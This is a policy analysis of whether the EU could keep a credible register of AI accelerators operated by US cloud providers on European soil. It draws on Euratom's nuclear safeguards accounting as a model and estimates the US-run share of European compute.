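# Foreign-headquartered cloud providers and the limits of EU-level compute accounting

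## What a European account of AI compute would record

Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that carry out many calculations in parallel. These chips are installed in servers in data centres. "Compute" means the computing power this hardware supplies. Many AI developers own few of these servers and rent them from cloud providers. The biggest providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers and run very large data centres around the world, including in Europe.

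Compute accounting means keeping a checked record of which AI chips exist, where they are, who runs them and how the stock changes. No EU body does this today. It is unclear whether one could do so credibly, because much of the hardware on EU territory belongs to US-headquartered companies that must obey both US and European law. Three non-EU hyperscalers control over 70% of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (June 2026).

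"Compute accounting" has other meanings in the literature. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues used it for an estimate of how much computing one customer consumes on one cluster of machines, which is close to what a cloud bill measures. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), it refers to itemised reports of the money and compute that developers put into their work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method closer to bookkeeping, which compares the total compute used in known data centres with the uses their operator has declared. If the declared uses explain nearly all of the total, little compute is left for a large secret project. All of these measure what chips have done. A register of the chips themselves comes earlier because, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International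 Agreements About AI Development* (2025), knowing where compute is located is often a necessary step towards verifying anything else about it.

Chips are also the easiest ingredient of AI to count. Baker and colleagues compare the ingredients by how specific they are to large-scale AI and how much physical space they take up. High-end chips are specialised and bulky, whereas a dataset or an algorithm leaves almost no physical trace. Very few factories make these chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes an international register in which chip makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer and each chip carries a unique identifier. According to the paper, it would be very hard to build an untraced factory for "ghost chips" near the state of the art.

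### Why a government would want one

The most ordinary reason to count AI compute is planning. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, and that target needs a starting figure. An author at RAND Europe has recommended in testimony that the EU set its targets as a percentage of global AI compute. That would require reliable totals for both the EU and the world, and the Commission does not yet have either. A unit already exists in the H100 equivalent, based on a widely used Nvidia accelerator. According to the think tank interface, the EU's plans for publicly backed AI computing sites would give each "AI factory" up to 25,000 H100 equivalents and each "gigafactory" at least 100,000. Counting in equivalents avoids treating old and new chips as the same.

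Governments also want to know how exposed they are to disruption from abroad. The Commission identifies the risk that a unilateral decision in a third country could disrupt cloud services in Europe. That risk is hard to estimate without knowing how much capacity such a decision would affect.

The most demanding use is to verify an international agreement on AI. Proposals for such agreements mostly rely on controlling hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the job into finding existing chips, ensuring that new chips go to monitored facilities, and stopping those facilities from breaking the rules. According to the paper, states would declare most existing chips when they join the agreement, and inspectors would then search for any that were undeclared.

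These uses require very different levels of precision. A planner can tolerate an error of several per cent. But if Europe had a million AI chips and its register was 99% complete, the missing 10,000 would be enough for what Baker and colleagues call large-scale use, defined as thousands of chips running for several months.

*AI Model Registries* (2024) warns that a register of hardware sites could help anyone planning sabotage or espionage, and that AI companies may resist disclosure because secrecy about their hardware gives them a competitive advantage. Both concerns are reasons to keep the details confidential and leave out small installations. Both seem to me worth taking seriously, since whoever maintains the register would benefit a good deal from the companies' cooperation.

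### What the EU has now

The EU's nearest equivalent is a database that collects figures on the energy and water larger data centres use, described in the European Commission's *Energy-efficient, sustainable data centres*, but it is not a register of chips. The Digital Decade programme, the EU's set of digital targets, covers the rollout of small "edge" computing sites but, as the Commission acknowledges, has no target for measuring progress in compute capacity or data centres. In 2024 the Commission asked outside consultants to find out how much capacity Europe had, and their findings appeared in August 2026 as its *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU*.

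Article 15 of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would have the Commission "identify and monitor" the compute available in the Union. The article itself does not require operators to report their chips. Parliament and the Council still have to decide on the proposal, on an equal footing, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* summary.

### Three facts about one hall

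In a hypothetical case, a German property company owns a data hall in Frankfurt, a US cloud provider has filled it with its own servers, and a French AI developer rents them. Engineers in Seattle manage the servers through the control plane, the software a cloud provider uses to allocate, monitor and shut off machines, often from another country. Such arrangements are common. SOMO's *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* points out that the big US technology companies own data centres in the EU and are also the largest customers of co-location companies, which build data centres and lease the space to others.

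A register would need to record separately where the hall's chips are, who operates them, and who uses them for what. These chips are in Frankfurt, the US provider operates them, and the French developer is using them to train a language model. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) found in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that earlier maps of the world's AI infrastructure often equated a data centre's location with control by the country around it. Such a map would count the Frankfurt hall as German compute, although no German company owns any of its chips or decides what they do.

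The term "operator" can cover more than one company at the same site. Richardson and colleagues apply it to any company that either runs a data centre's operations or provides cloud services from it. If the property company's staff look after the power and cooling, both it and the US provider fit that description. An account of chips should list the company that controls the servers and record the landlord in a separate column. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes recording each chip's serial number, ownership history, place of use, declared purpose and every transfer.

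### Two kinds of jurisdiction

Territorial jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over things and conduct within its borders. Nationality jurisdiction is its authority over its own citizens and companies, including their conduct abroad. International law recognises both, and both can apply to activity in the same building. Germany has territorial jurisdiction over the Frankfurt hall and what anyone does there. The United States has nationality jurisdiction over the cloud provider, wherever its servers are, and France has nationality jurisdiction over the developer. An EU regulation would apply to the hall on the same territorial basis as German law.

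The table shows which state has the authority to demand each answer, provided that it passes a law for the purpose.

| The accountant's question | Who holds the answer | Which state can compel it |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a data centre here, and how much power does it draw? | The property company and the grid operator | Germany, through territory |
| Which accelerators are in the racks, and how many? | The US provider; the chip maker has its own sales records | Germany, by ordering a count in the hall; the United States, by ordering the provider to open its books |
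| What has arrived or left since the last count? | The US provider; the property company sees deliveries | Germany for movements at the hall; the United States for the provider's records |
| Who can shut the machines off? | The provider's engineers in Seattle | The United States, through both territory and nationality; Germany, through the provider's business there |
| Who rents the machines? | The US provider and the French developer | The United States for the provider; France for the developer; Germany, through the provider's business there |
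| What are the machines computing? | The French developer; the provider sees how heavily it uses them | France, through both territory and nationality |

Germany can compel the landlord most easily, but the landlord knows least about the chips. The developer knows its own work but may not know which machines run it, since cloud customers usually rent capacity in a region rather than particular servers in a particular hall. Only the US provider can readily connect location, operation and customer, and the United States can also give that provider orders.

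Richardson and colleagues call an operator of this kind a "jurisdictional hook", a legal basis on which a government can claim authority over a matter otherwise outside its reach. They distinguish this claim from actual control, which depends on the government's power to enforce, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. US officials can demand records from headquarters, but they cannot inspect the Frankfurt hall without Germany's consent. German officials can enter the hall, but there may be nobody on site with the authority to explain the thousands of machines running there.

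### Four tests of a credible account

A credible account has to be complete, correct, current and enforceable.

The register is complete if it includes every site above the chosen size. Public information falls well short of that. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, had identified the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it could trace 15.7 million, about 78%, to an owning company. Epoch AI was looking only for large, visible facilities, so a body with legal powers should do better. Satellites would help it find big sites, but they may miss those below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents, and a rented hall inside a shared building is even harder to identify. A duty to report does not close the gap on its own. Only a minority of data centres submitted figures to the EU energy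 database, and some member states sent nothing, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. The register could also overcount, since the Frankfurt chips would appear three times if the landlord, the provider and the developer each reported them.

Someone should be able to check an account's figures against evidence that the declaring company does not control. Suppose the provider declares 8,000 H100s in Frankfurt. At about one kilowatt per chip, the ratio implied by the satellite figures, they should draw about 8 megawatts when busy. If the grid operator's meter shows 12 megawatts, the provider would have to explain the difference. A reading of 8 would only weakly support the declaration, because ordinary servers can draw the same power, so an inspector would still have to look in the racks. Checking how heavily the chips are used is harder still. Baker and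 colleagues write that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation even from physical measurements, since its utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%.

The account needs regular updates, but the three facts change at different speeds. A building stays in place for decades, servers are added and removed over months or years, and a cloud customer can leave within an hour. Tripling capacity in five to seven years means growth of roughly 17% to 25% a year. At that rate, a register one year out of date would miss about 15% to 20% of existing capacity, even before counting replacements of old chips. Location and operator could plausibly be reported in a periodic return, with prompt notice of large changes. A record of users would need something closer to a live feed from the provider, which is a much bigger demand.

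The account is enforceable if a provider that refuses to report faces consequences even when a foreign state objects. If Washington forbade the provider to disclose its Frankfurt inventory, Germany could fine the provider, which has property and customers in the country, or close the hall. Closing the hall would also halt the French developer's training run, so carrying out the threat would hurt Europe too, and the provider would know it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions out of their analysis, and engineering alone cannot remove this friction. The closest European precedent is Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose inspectors check civil nuclear material regardless of who owns the plant.

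## How Euratom accounts for nuclear material held by foreign-owned operators

Euratom has the same member states as the EU but its own treaty. That 1957 treaty makes the European Commission responsible for checking that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its declared use. These checks, called safeguards, rely on reports from the companies that hold the material and on visits by Commission inspectors. According to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023), safeguards are an exclusive competence of Euratom, and the Commission operates them for all member states.

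At least one large plant covered by Euratom's accounting system belongs to a company headquartered in the United States. The Commission therefore already has rules for counting nuclear material in a plant whose owners are subject to another government's laws.

### Duties follow the installation

Article 77 of the Euratom Treaty requires the Commission to satisfy itself that users do not divert ores, source materials (mainly natural and depleted uranium) or special fissile materials (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) from their declared uses. The Commission must also satisfy itself that users respect any safeguards commitments Euratom has made to a foreign state. Article 78 requires anyone who sets up or operates a nuclear installation to declare its technical characteristics, and Article 79 requires records that allow the Commission to account for the material.

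The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) replaced a 2005 regulation and has applied since 6 July 2025, according to a notice by the European Commission (2025). It defines an operator as any person or undertaking that plans to set up an installation, or is legally responsible for setting up or operating one. The definition does not mention the operator's ownership or the location of its headquarters. However, the Commission's questionnaire for reactors has separate lines for the owner and the operator, a separation that the Frankfurt hall would need.

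Under Article 41 of the regulation, if a person or company established outside Euratom's territory controls an installation, the installation's local management must fulfil every obligation in the regulation. Local managers therefore cannot meet these obligations by referring an inspector to headquarters. Euratom's 1959 rules already placed the duty to declare on the local managements of such establishments, and the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005* (2005) also has an article on installations controlled from outside the Community (Euratom).

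Article 81 of the treaty gives inspectors access at all times to the places, data and people they need in order to check the material. The host state may send officials with them, but those officials may not delay the visit. If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission can ask the President of the EU's Court of Justice for a compulsory order, and the President must decide within three days. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and submit it to the President for approval afterwards.

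Article 83 lists four penalties in order of severity: a warning, the loss of benefits such as financial assistance, up to four months under an outside administrator, and the withdrawal of some or all of the nuclear material. It does not include fines. For a foreign-owned plant, appointing an administrator may be more useful than a fine, because it takes effect at the plant and doesn't depend on a court in the owner's country.

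Article 86 makes special fissile materials the property of the Community. A company that has properly acquired enriched uranium has an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to its treaty obligations, but does not formally own it. The duty to report comes from operating the installation and does not depend on Community ownership. Operators also have to report natural and depleted uranium, which Article 86 does not cover and which remain under national property law. An EU body would therefore not need to own any accelerators to require a count of them.

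The regulation also addresses the companies' concern about secrecy by requiring the Commission to handle their information under its own security rules. Under the preamble, the Commission should make every effort to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets.

### One batch of uranium through the books

Suppose a plant in the EU makes reactor fuel and starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4%. This means that 4% of the uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors.

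The plant's operator sent the Commission a preliminary declaration once it had defined the main design options, and a complete one at least 200 days before the first delivery of uranium. The Commission then consulted the operator and the member state and adopted a decision specific to the plant. The decision divides the plant into "material balance areas", zones for which the operator can measure all the nuclear material that enters, leaves or remains. It also sets where the operator takes measurements and how often it takes stock, and it covers surveillance.

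How much the operator has to report depends partly on how suitable its material is for non-peaceful purposes. The regulation measures this in "effective kilograms". For uranium enriched to 1% or more, this is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so the plant's opening stock comes to 1,000 × 0.04², or 1.6 effective kilograms. Places that hold one effective kilogram or less have lighter duties, and a national authority can group very small holders and report for them. A compute register could set a similar threshold in H100 equivalents and give small server rooms lighter duties.

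In March the plant receives 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4% from the United States. An operator must give the Commission advance notice of any single import above one effective kilogram, and this one is 0.32. The same threshold applies to the total imported from one country over any 12 months, so a plant expecting four such deliveries in that time, or 1.28 effective kilograms, would have to give notice. The notice must reach the Commission at least five working days before anyone unpacks the material.

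The operator weighs the delivery and enters it in the accounts as a batch, a portion of material treated as a single unit. The entry records the weight, isotopic composition, date, sender and any conditions a foreign government has attached. If the sender's documents give 200.1 kilograms and the plant's scales show 200.0, the 0.1-kilogram discrepancy is a "shipper/receiver difference", which the regulation defines separately.

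By 15 April the operator sends the Commission an inventory change report covering everything that entered or left the area in March. It has to file a report even for a month without changes, carrying the old balance forward, which lets the Commission distinguish a quiet month from a missing report. Staff at the factory then turn the batch into pellets and load them into fuel assemblies. Over the year the plant ships 150 kilograms to customers, and each shipment appears in the report for its month.

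The operator takes stock every calendar year, with no more than 14 months between one physical inventory and the next. It sends the Commission a programme for the work at least 40 days ahead. Staff then measure all the uranium in the area and find 1,049.5 kilograms. Within 30 days the operator must submit a list of every batch and a material balance report, which sets the result against the books:

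1,000 kg opening stock + 200 kg received − 150 kg shipped = 1,050 kg expected

1,050 kg expected − 1,049.5 kg found = 0.5 kg unaccounted for

The half-kilogram gap may not mean that any uranium is missing. Uranium powder sticks to filters and pipes, and every scale has some error. Suppose each of the four measured totals has an independent error of 0.05%. The errors are then about 0.5 kilograms on the opening stock, 0.1 on receipts, 0.075 on shipments and 0.52 on the closing stock. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 0.74 kilograms, so measurement error alone could easily produce a gap of 0.5.

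The regulation requires operators to keep estimates of their random and systematic errors. Plants that handle loose material must also test whether the material balance is acceptable given those errors. An operator must send a special report without delay if an unusual incident leads it to think it has lost material. Euratom also verifies operators' declarations and inspects their sites, as the UK Government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections* describes for British plants before Brexit.

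### The same sum for chips

A compute account could use the same calculation. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 20,000 accelerators, receives 5,000, removes 1,000, and has 23,990 at the annual count.

| | Uranium (kg) | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Received | 200 | 5,000 |
| Shipped or removed | 150 | 1,000 |
| Expected at closing | 1,050 | 24,000 |
| Found at closing | 1,049.5 | 23,990 |
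| Unaccounted for | 0.5 | 10 |

The two gaps are almost the same relative size, 0.048% for the uranium and 0.042% for the chips, but they call for different responses. The uranium gap could be measurement error. An inspector can count chips exactly and, if the register includes serial numbers, identify the ten missing ones. The inspector can then check whether someone scanned a rack badly, returned faulty boards to the manufacturer without recording it, or stole the chips.

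Chips are easier to count than uranium powder. They are more like finished fuel assemblies, which the regulation calls "items" because staff can identify and count them individually. Counting chips would still take work, and inspectors would probably check a sample of servers instead of opening every one.

The analogy fails when it comes to use. Using uranium means putting it in a reactor, and diverting it means moving or processing it. Both change the stock, so a sound material balance is good evidence that nobody has diverted anything. An accelerator, however, can work for a customer on another continent without leaving its rack. If the French developer in Frankfurt gave up its servers in June and an unknown company rented them the same day, the June inventory change report would correctly show no change.

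Military use shows the same problem. Euratom safeguards don't cover material that a member state has assigned to defence, and the regulation has special rules for French installations that alternate between civil and defence-related material. Under those rules, material can be tracked through the plant. But a cloud provider could switch the same chips from a civilian customer to a defence ministry on the same day, with no delivery to record.

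The EU could therefore use a chip balance to find out how much hardware it has and who operates it, which is most of what a planner needs. Inspectors verifying an agreement on how developers may use AI hardware would also need other evidence.

A compute regulation would also need updating more often than Euratom's 2005 safeguards rules, which were replaced after 20 years, because a list of accelerators from 2005 would be of no use for counting today's AI chips. According to the Commission's notice on the new safeguards regulation, a 2022 evaluation found the 2005 rules successful but gradually less effective, mostly because of technological progress and developments in the nuclear sector.

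### Westinghouse at Västerås

Westinghouse Electric Company, which makes nuclear fuel and designs reactors, has its headquarters in Cranberry Township, Pennsylvania, but its owners are not simply American. Westinghouse reported that a consortium led by the investment group Brookfield and the uranium producer Cameco, both listed in Toronto and New York, bought it in 2023. Nuclear Engineering International gives their stakes as 51% for Brookfield and 49% for Cameco, and also reports a strategic partnership with the US government to build reactors.

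Westinghouse's Swedish company has a fuel factory at Västerås, west of Stockholm, in which the US government plainly has a strategic interest. The head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, visited in March 2023. The agency's *NNSA Administrator visits Westinghouse Sweden facility* (2023) describes the factory as a supplier of fuel and equipment to reactors around the world and a viable alternative to Russia.

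The factory is still subject to Euratom's rules. The regulation covers fabrication plants and has a dedicated questionnaire for them. Sweden is a "non-nuclear-weapon" member state, so the special arrangements for French defence sites don't apply. Because a company in Pennsylvania controls the plant, Article 41 places the duties on the plant's local management, so an inspector can ask someone in Västerås about a missing batch. At the time of the American visit, the managing director of Westinghouse Electric Sweden was Aziz Dag, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

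The sale to Brookfield and Cameco did not change the factory operator's duty to report its uranium every month and count it every year.

Operators must also declare changes to their facilities. The construction company AF Gruppen (2025) is building an extension to the factory with process areas, technical rooms and offices, and expects to finish in the first quarter of 2027. The factory continues to operate during the work. If such work significantly changes the layout, especially the access routes to nuclear material, the operator must declare it as soon as it decides to proceed, and at least 20 days before work starts. It must declare other changes within 30 days of completing them. A similar rule for data centres would require operators to report new halls to a register early, even if a board in Seattle had approved the spending.

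Västerås is a favourable test, though, because the US government wants Euratom's safeguards to work and a fuel factory needs staff and equipment on site. The case shows that strict accounting is possible when an operator is headquartered abroad, but not how the system would cope if the headquarters or its home government wanted to keep the Commission from seeing the operator's records.

### American claims in a European account

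Euratom also tracks conditions that foreign governments have placed on the material, many of them set by the United States. US law requires a framework agreement before the country can export reactors, critical reactor parts or reactor fuel to another state, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026). The agreement with Euratom appears in the Official Journal of the European Communities as *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996). The parties signed it on 7 November 1995 and 29 March 1996, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the European Atomic Energy Community* (2006), a later agreement on fusion research. It took effect on 12 April 1996 and replaced, among others, a 1983 agreement between the United States and Sweden.

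The uranium becomes subject to the agreement when it enters European territory, provided the United States has notified Euratom of the transfer and Euratom has acknowledged the notice. From then on, the operator's records must show an "obligation code", which identifies the foreign conditions that apply. The code appears in the monthly reports, the annual inventory, and the import and export notices.

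Operators may mix uranium with different codes unless an agreement forbids it. Because nobody can separate the atoms again, the regulation assigns the codes by proportion. Suppose the fuel plant's opening 1,000 kilograms carried no foreign conditions and the 200 kilograms from the United States did. After the plant blends them, one-sixth of everything it produces carries the US code. The operator would record 25 of the 150 kilograms shipped, and 175 of the 1,050 remaining, as US-obligated. An operator can also ask the Commission to exchange obligations between two equivalent quantities, which changes their codes without moving any uranium.

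These labels depend on the uranium's history, not on the nationality of the company holding it. A wholly French company could hold a large stock of US-obligated uranium, and the Västerås factory could, in principle, process uranium with no US code.

The code matters when an operator wants to do something sensitive with the material. European operators may enrich US-obligated uranium up to 20%, and beyond that only under conditions both sides have agreed in writing. They may reprocess spent fuel, separating its reusable uranium and plutonium, in facilities belonging to a listed peaceful programme. When the agreement was signed, CORDIS, the EU's research information service, described this reprocessing permission as a generic consent, in contrast to activities the agreement freely allows, such as enrichment up to 20%. In a 1995 message in govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United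 States*, President Clinton's administration called the arrangement an advance, long-term approval and cited Euratom's non-proliferation record as a reason.

The United States gives Euratom a list of third countries that may receive exports of US-obligated low-enriched uranium, and each must have its own nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Both sides can consider other destinations case by case. If a transfer needs a foreign government's prior consent, the European Commission's regulation forbids it until the Commission has confirmed that the consent exists. European law thus enforces an American veto inside the EU, and the Commission can use the ledger to see where that veto applies.

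European governments accepted this with some unease. During the negotiations, the European side was reluctant to accept terms under which American consent rights could expand unpredictably and disrupt the industry's long-term planning, but it knew that trade in US-obligated material would stop without an agreement. Under the final text, neither party may use the agreement to gain an unfair commercial advantage or to interfere with the other's nuclear programme.

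The United States can demand its material back in a few extreme cases, such as a non-nuclear-weapon member state exploding a nuclear device. It must first consult Euratom and allow time for corrective measures, and it must pay fair market value and the costs of removal before it takes anything. Euratom has a matching right if the United States uses material covered by the agreement in a nuclear explosion.

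Article 6 is probably the most useful part of the agreement for compute accounting. It requires safeguards in Europe by Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites worldwide. The United States does not ask for a separate count. One European account therefore serves both the EU and a foreign supplier, which has good reason to want it to be accurate.

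The agreement had an initial term of 30 years. The catalogue entry for its text in the Official Journal of the European Communities gives 11 April 2026 as the end of validity, with a reference to Article 14. Under that article, the agreement continues for successive five-year periods unless either side gives six months' notice of termination before a period ends. Several obligations would survive termination, including those on peaceful use, safeguards and transfers to third countries, so uranium already supplied to Europe can remain subject to the supplier's conditions after the agreement ends.

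### What could defeat an account of cloud hardware

Euratom's experience suggests that foreign headquarters alone do not prevent credible accounting. A law can place duties on the local operator, give inspectors access and even require records of a foreign government's claims. Four differences between a fuel factory and a cloud data centre could still prevent credible accounting of compute: records and control held abroad, conflicting legal duties, dependence on the supplier, and workloads that move in seconds.

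At Västerås, an inspector can compare the original operating records with the uranium in the building. A cloud provider, however, may keep its hardware inventory in the United States and run its European machines from there. A rule like Article 41 would make the local managers responsible for the return, but they might not have permission to open the inventory database. An administrator sent to take over the Frankfurt hall as a penalty would control the building, but engineers in Seattle could still lock everyone out of the servers. The EU could reduce this problem by requiring each provider to keep a current inventory in Europe and give named local staff access to it. Inspectors could also count the chips without help from Seattle, but they would still need the provider's records to know how many to expect.

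A nuclear operator's duties to Euratom and the United States are largely compatible, because the two sides negotiated them together. Article 104 of the Euratom Treaty also prevents a company from using an agreement or contract with a foreign state or company to evade its Euratom obligations. A US statute or court order is harder to deal with than a contract. If one prohibited a cloud provider from disclosing its inventory, the provider would have to break either American or European law, and a European rule declaring the American order irrelevant would not protect the parent company in the United States. For nuclear material, the US-Euratom agreement avoids much of this conflict by settling in advance whose safeguards will be accepted. The EU does not yet have a chip count that the United States could accept in the same way.

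Europe also depends on foreign suppliers for nuclear fuel, but a supplier cannot disable fuel once it has been delivered. With some exceptions, the treaty also gives a public body, the Euratom Supply Agency, the exclusive right to conclude contracts for the supply of nuclear material from inside or outside the Community. Euratom can therefore learn of many deliveries from a source other than the operator's accounts. A cloud customer, by contrast, needs the provider's software and permission every day, and US export rules can affect the supply of new chips. A penalty that interrupts a hyperscaler's services would also hurt its European customers. It would therefore be wise to develop other sources of information before any dispute, such as delivery records from chip makers, so that an accurate count does not depend on the provider's cooperation.

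Workloads are the hardest of the four to fit into Euratom's methods. The Commission must receive notice of a uranium export at least eight working days before packing, which is practical because nuclear shipments are slow. A cloud provider can send one request to a language model in Frankfurt and the next to one in Virginia. Large training runs are harder to move, because the developer has to transfer the data and the partly trained model, but the move can still take far less than the month between reports. More frequent hardware reports would not capture these moves, because the chips stay where they are. A European body could start by using the methods Euratom applies well, keeping a monthly record of chips and physically counting them once a year, and leave workloads to a separate system.

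## How much computing capacity in Europe is run by US companies

US cloud providers probably run most of the AI chips that an EU accounting body would have to count, so the body probably could not treat them as a special case, as it could a single American-controlled fuel factory. There appears to be no public count of the AI chips in the EU by the nationality of the company that runs them. Researchers and officials have instead measured things that should roughly follow the number of chips: investment in data centres, the places where cloud companies offer AI chips, cloud revenue, and demand for data centre space.

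### Investment in data centre projects

Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. The projects include supercomputers and clouds, and some were still only planned. The researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", including partnerships with large companies. They then checked the articles and announcements behind the answers and recorded 26 details of each project, including the host country, the operator and the reported investment.

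To identify operators, the researchers started with a list of well-known companies. The American companies included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, IBM and Equinix, and the European ones were Orange, Telefónica and OVH. The researchers reviewed each case by hand and did not count companies that had supplied only money or hardware. Most projects had not published the number of chips they used, so the researchers used investment, which totaled $360 billion, as a stand-in for capacity.

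| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host country, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

US companies ran fewer than one in five projects, but these made up almost half of the investment because US companies tend to run the more expensive sites. Their share of investment could be much higher, because the investment in the last row is unattributed. It would be 48% if US companies ran none of the unattributed projects and 84% if they ran all of them. For AI projects, the bounds are 56% and 81%.

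Leaving out projects without a known operator gives a US share of investment of about 75%, both overall and for AI. This assumes that those projects resemble the others, which may not be true. Richardson and colleagues suggest that some were planned sites that had not yet announced an operator. News reports would also be more likely to mention Microsoft or Amazon than a small local company, so the true US share could well be below 75%.

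These figures all cover the world outside the United States, and the paper gives no separate total for the EU. It reports that US operators were common throughout Europe, while Chinese operators were concentrated in Africa and South Asia. The dataset records each project's host country, so an EU figure could be calculated. However, 775 projects in 123 countries is only about six per country, so a few large announcements could easily determine the result. France, Ireland and the Netherlands each had more than ten projects, but about a quarter of the projects in each had reported delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks, so an announced investment there may not have become a working data centre.

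Investment is also an imperfect guide to who runs the chips. Investment figures count a euro spent on land or cooling the same as a euro spent on accelerators. Equinix, one of the American companies on the starting list, mainly rents out space in its data centres, so the servers in a building it runs may belong to a French bank. Conversely, a European landlord may be listed as the operator of a hall full of Microsoft's servers.

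### Where cloud companies offer AI chips

Cloud companies divide their infrastructure into "regions", each a cluster of connected data centres near a named city. Customers renting an AI chip have to choose a region, and the provider's website shows which types of chip are available there. Researchers at the University of Oxford have used this public information to take two censuses of AI compute.

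*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, reports the first census, taken in October 2023. It covered three US and three Chinese providers and found 187 cloud regions worldwide, 101 of which offered GPUs. The paper's total for the EU is 34 regions, 11 of them with GPUs, but its figures for individual EU countries add up to only 29 and 9. Only one EU region, in the Netherlands, offered Nvidia's H100, then the most powerful chip for training common AI models, compared with eight in the United States. Because the census left out European providers, it can't show what share of Europe's capacity those providers run.

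The second census added three European companies: Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. In their paper on it, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, divide the question of who has "compute sovereignty" into three levels:

1. How much AI compute is on a country's territory?
2. What is the nationality of the companies that own the data centres?
3. What is the nationality of the companies whose accelerators are inside?

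If the US provider had filled the Frankfurt hall with Nvidia chips, the computing capacity there would count as German on the first level and American on the third. The second level would be harder to settle because the building and the servers have different owners.

The EU has more regions with AI accelerators on its territory than the United States or China. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the census found 132 in total, including 27 in the EU, 26 in the United States and 22 in China. The EU had 11 in the 2023 census, but the increase isn't a reliable measure of growth because the second census covered more providers. China's count fell from 27 to 22, which also suggests that the two censuses aren't directly comparable.

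The researchers describe a country as most sovereign when domestically owned cloud companies run data centres on its territory. Only the United States, China and "a handful of European countries" met that standard. This result depends partly on which nine companies the researchers chose, and they acknowledge that smaller local providers outside the census may contribute meaningfully to AI compute in their home markets.

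American companies are strongest on the third level. Most of the chips in the census came from Nvidia, and Richardson and colleagues found US-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had GPU data. A European company can therefore own and run a data centre and still depend on American chips. A register of operators should count such a data centre as European and record the chip maker separately.

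Neither census can show the US share of Europe's chips, because both count a region with a few hundred accelerators the same as one with 50,000. The EU has one more AI region than the United States, but according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), it has 20% of the world's installed data centre capacity, compared with 42% for the United States. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* presents the same method as a tool for governments, but identifies the lack of data on quantities as the method's main limitation.

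Lehdonvirta and colleagues tried to fill this gap by interviewing ten experts, including three from hyperscalers. None would or could provide numbers. The researchers report that hyperscalers keep how many GPUs they have in each region highly confidential. The experts generally agreed that an American region was likely to have more chips of a given type than a region elsewhere.

### Cloud revenue

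European officials often cite a market share of about 70% for three US hyperscalers. This is a share of revenue from rented computing infrastructure and the software platforms that providers offer on top of it. According to the European Commission, the largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, each had 2% in 2024. European providers' combined share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has been stable since.

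If the three hyperscalers have 70% of revenue and European companies have 15%, the remaining 15% belongs to other companies, and much of that is probably American too. For the second quarter of 2024, the market research firm Synergy Research Group ranked Oracle, Salesforce and IBM next in Europe after Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The US share of revenue is therefore between 70% and 85%, and probably closer to 85%.

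European providers increased their revenue even as their market share fell, because the market was growing quickly and US companies captured most of the growth. The market was worth around €70 billion by 2022, so the European providers' 15% share was still more than €10 billion.

Revenue share differs from share of chips partly because cloud customers buy much more than AI computing. Their bills include storage, databases and ordinary servers, and a company could spend millions of euros without using an accelerator. US hyperscalers also sell more services than European providers. Amazon offers around 200, while OVHcloud and Scaleway, a French provider, offer around 80 each. If the additional services bring in extra revenue from the same hardware, the US share of revenue will be higher than the US share of servers.

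Prices can have a similar effect. The European Commission cites a report by Leitmotiv Digital which found that European providers charge five to ten times less than the dominant companies for digital resources. Suppose US companies receive 85% of revenue and European companies 15%. If both charged the same price for the same hardware, the US share of hardware would also be 85%. If US prices were twice as high, the share would be 74%, and if they were five times as high, it would be 53%:

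85 ÷ (85 + 5 × 15) = 85 ÷ 160 = 53%

A fivefold difference seems too large for AI chips, which all providers buy mainly from the same manufacturer. But a twofold difference would still move the estimate by 11 percentage points.

Correcting other errors could raise the estimate. European telecoms companies have mostly entered the cloud business as partners of US providers, and the European Commission describes them as de facto resellers. Some revenue that appears European may therefore come from servers that an American company runs. A technology company's own use of its chips may also produce no cloud revenue. If Meta trained a model on its own cluster in Europe, the chips would be American-run but would not appear in the market figures.

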